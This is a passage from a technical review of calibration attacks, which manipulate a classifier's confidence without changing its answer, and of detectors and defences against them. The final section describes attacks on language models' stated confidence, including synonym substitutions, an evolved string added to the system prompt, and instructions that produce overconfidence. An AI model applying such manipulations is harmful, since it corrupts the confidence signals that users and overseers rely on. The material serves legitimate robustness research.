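As printed, however, the algorithm stops early only if the confidence exactly equals the value drawn, which almost never happens with continuous numbers. The results suggest that the searches ran past the values drawn. On CIFAR-100, the ViT's average confidence was 88.2%, so the value drawn is above the starting confidence about 12% of the time. If those searches ended at 97.4%, the average after the overconfidence attack, and the rest at 40.4%, the average after the underconfidence attack, the overall average would be 47.2%, close to the measured 47.1%. Searches that stopped at the value drawn should have averaged roughly 58% or more. The same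 calculation comes within one percentage point of the measured average for the other five combinations of network and dataset. The random draw therefore seems to have determined only whether each attack raised or lowered the confidence.

With a better stopping rule, a score-based attacker can bring the confidence to within about two percentage points of a chosen value in very few queries. In a separate test, Obadinma and colleagues started with images whose confidence was close to 80% or 90% and stopped the attack once the confidence had moved by at least ten percentage points. On ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, lowering the confidence from 80% to 70% took 6.5 queries on average and ended at 67.9%. Raising it from 80% to 90% took 9.8 queries and ended at 91.3%.

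They conclude from this test that lowering confidence is easier than raising it. On ResNet-50, most of the difference at 80% comes from measuring confidence as a probability. In log-odds, the move from 80% to 90% is 1.5 times as long as the move from 80% to 70%, and it took 1.5 times as many queries. The ViT results fit their conclusion better, since raising confidence took 55.8 queries and lowering it took 8.8.

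### Detection and defence

Detectors that catch ordinary attacks do much worse against attacks that change only the confidence. SpectralDefense looks for unusual frequencies in a network's features. On CIFAR-100, its probability of ranking an attacked picture above a clean one was 100% for ordinary Square Attack images, 70.5% for underconfidence attacks and 52.3% for overconfidence attacks. Guessing would give 50%. The overconfidence figure is less alarming than it looks because the median overconfidence attack on ResNet-50 took one query, so at least half of the pictures probably had at most one square of changes to detect.

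The next table shows the ECE on CIFAR-100 before and after maximum miscalibration with several defences.

| Defence | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ViT, before | ViT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.014 | 0.568 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.026 | 0.537 |
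| AAA | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling improves calibration on clean pictures but can't restore it on attacked ones. If two classes tie for the top probability, no temperature can lift either above 50%. Adversarial training helps somewhat but lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%. Three heavily trained networks from a public robustness ranking changed much less under attack, ending with calibration errors between 0.209 and 0.248. But their errors were already between 0.137 and 0.190 before the attack, and their accuracy was only 62% to 69%.

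Obadinma and colleagues propose two defences. The first trains the network on underconfident and overconfident images from their white-box attack, and it protected less well than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The second, compression scaling, maps all confidences into the top three or four of 15 bins, so the reported confidence never falls below about 80% or 73%, respectively. It had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack in five of six combinations of network and dataset.

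We can infer little from that result about whether the scores remain useful. Calibration attacks never change the accuracy, so a system that always reported its known accuracy as its confidence would have an ECE of about zero before and after any such attack, yet nobody could use its scores to decide which predictions to check. Compression scaling is meant to preserve the order of predictions by confidence. After a successful maximum miscalibration attack, the wrong answers are at the top of that order, so rejecting the least confident predictions would discard right answers first.

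### Flattening the whole output

An attack could get closer to the limit of 1 − q/K by giving every class the same probability. The Luxembourg group's "flat" attack is designed to do this, with a target of about 0.1 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Unlike a calibration attack, it is not constrained to keep the original label. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny difference determines which class ranks first, so the label can easily change.

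Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, compared two fitness functions that reward low confidence. Their search doesn't alter an existing picture. It uses a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of a requested class, and evolves those numbers. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and pₖ is the probability of the requested class, the functions are

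f₁ = 1 − p₁

f₂ = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − pₖ)

Higher is better for the attacker. Here is how they score four possible outputs with ten classes:

| Output | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Requested class 99%, another class 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| One wrong class 99%, another wrong class 1% | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| All ten classes 10% | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Two wrong classes 50% each | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The first function, f₁, favours similar confidence in every class, regardless of which label ranks first. The second, f₂, favours a tie between two wrong classes, so it rewards a change of label. On MNIST, 24% of the images generated with f₁ and 35% of those generated with f₂ counted as attacks.

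Nesmachnow and Toutouh define attacks broadly enough to include images for which the top two classes are nearly tied. Human judgement is therefore essential, because a near tie is a fault in the classifier only if people can clearly see which digit the image shows. A generated digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should get low confidence. The percentages also count every image produced during the runs, many of which are probably closely related.

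### Large changes that leave the answer alone

An attacker can also change a picture beyond recognition while keeping the predicted label and a high confidence. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by reversing the fast gradient sign method. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss on the correct class. The step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so the picture keeps changing even when the model's confidence is already close to 100%.

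They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in 250 steps, with a nominal perturbation size of 80 brightness levels out of 255. Inception-v3 still labeled 80.6% of the altered pictures correctly, with an average confidence of 88.0%. A version of the attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raised these figures to 91.7% and 94.4%. The altered pictures looked like noise, and their structural similarity to the originals was below 0.01.

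The exact size of the perturbation is unclear. The reported signal-to-noise ratios of 6 to 7 decibels correspond to a typical change of at least 110 levels, which is impossible if no pixel value changes by more than 80 levels. One of the two measures probably uses a different pixel scale.

This attack needs the network's gradients, and its pictures hardly transfer to other networks, which gave the right label to less than 4% of them. Nie and colleagues suggest that an intruder could use such a picture to pass as an authorised person in a face-recognition system, but the intruder would need access to that system's network. A black-box version might be possible, because the overconfidence objective works without gradients and Nguyen and colleagues evolved unrecognisable high-confidence pictures using only scores.

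The result means that perturbation size alone is a poor guide to an attack's effect on the prediction. A perturbation far larger than the smallest one that changes the predicted label can still leave the label the same and the confidence almost unchanged.

### Confidence that language models state

A language model can state its confidence as part of its answer, for example by choosing option A and adding "80%". An attacker can use this number as a score even when the provider hides the model's internal probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to a question that lower the stated confidence while keeping the meaning similar. One method deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the confidence most, then replaces those with synonyms. Another randomly swaps, removes or replaces words.

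On Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, the random method lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points. Averaged over all questions, the drop was 7.6 points, compared with 4.8 points on GPT-4o.

These attacks can change the answer as well as the confidence. On average, the random method changed 42% of the correct answers and 74% of the incorrect ones. Part of the drop in confidence may therefore come from the change of answer, which makes the results hard to compare with calibration attacks on images.

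Obadinma and Zhu also used a genetic algorithm to evolve a string of words that an attacker adds to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The algorithm starts with words from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty. The same evolved string works on many questions. It lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence by 10.3 points on average, compared with 0.3 for random words, and by 29.5 points in the most vulnerable setting. GPT-3.5 was much more resistant, and its stated confidence fell by at most 5.6 points on two of the three sets of questions.

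Making a model overconfident may not require a search. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3-8B to answer with conviction and avoid hesitation, and used an automated search to find a similar instruction for GPT-4o-mini. They tested 19 ways of estimating whether an answer is reliable, including stated confidence. With these instructions, many became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while typos and earlier conversation had little effect on most. Methods that compare several sampled answers to the same question were less affected than the rest.

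All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. Even without an attack, stated confidence was a poor basis for a rejection threshold. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds on Llama-3-8B's stated confidence to catch a chosen share of wrong answers. On new questions from the same dataset, the share caught missed the target by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with under 5 points for most other methods.
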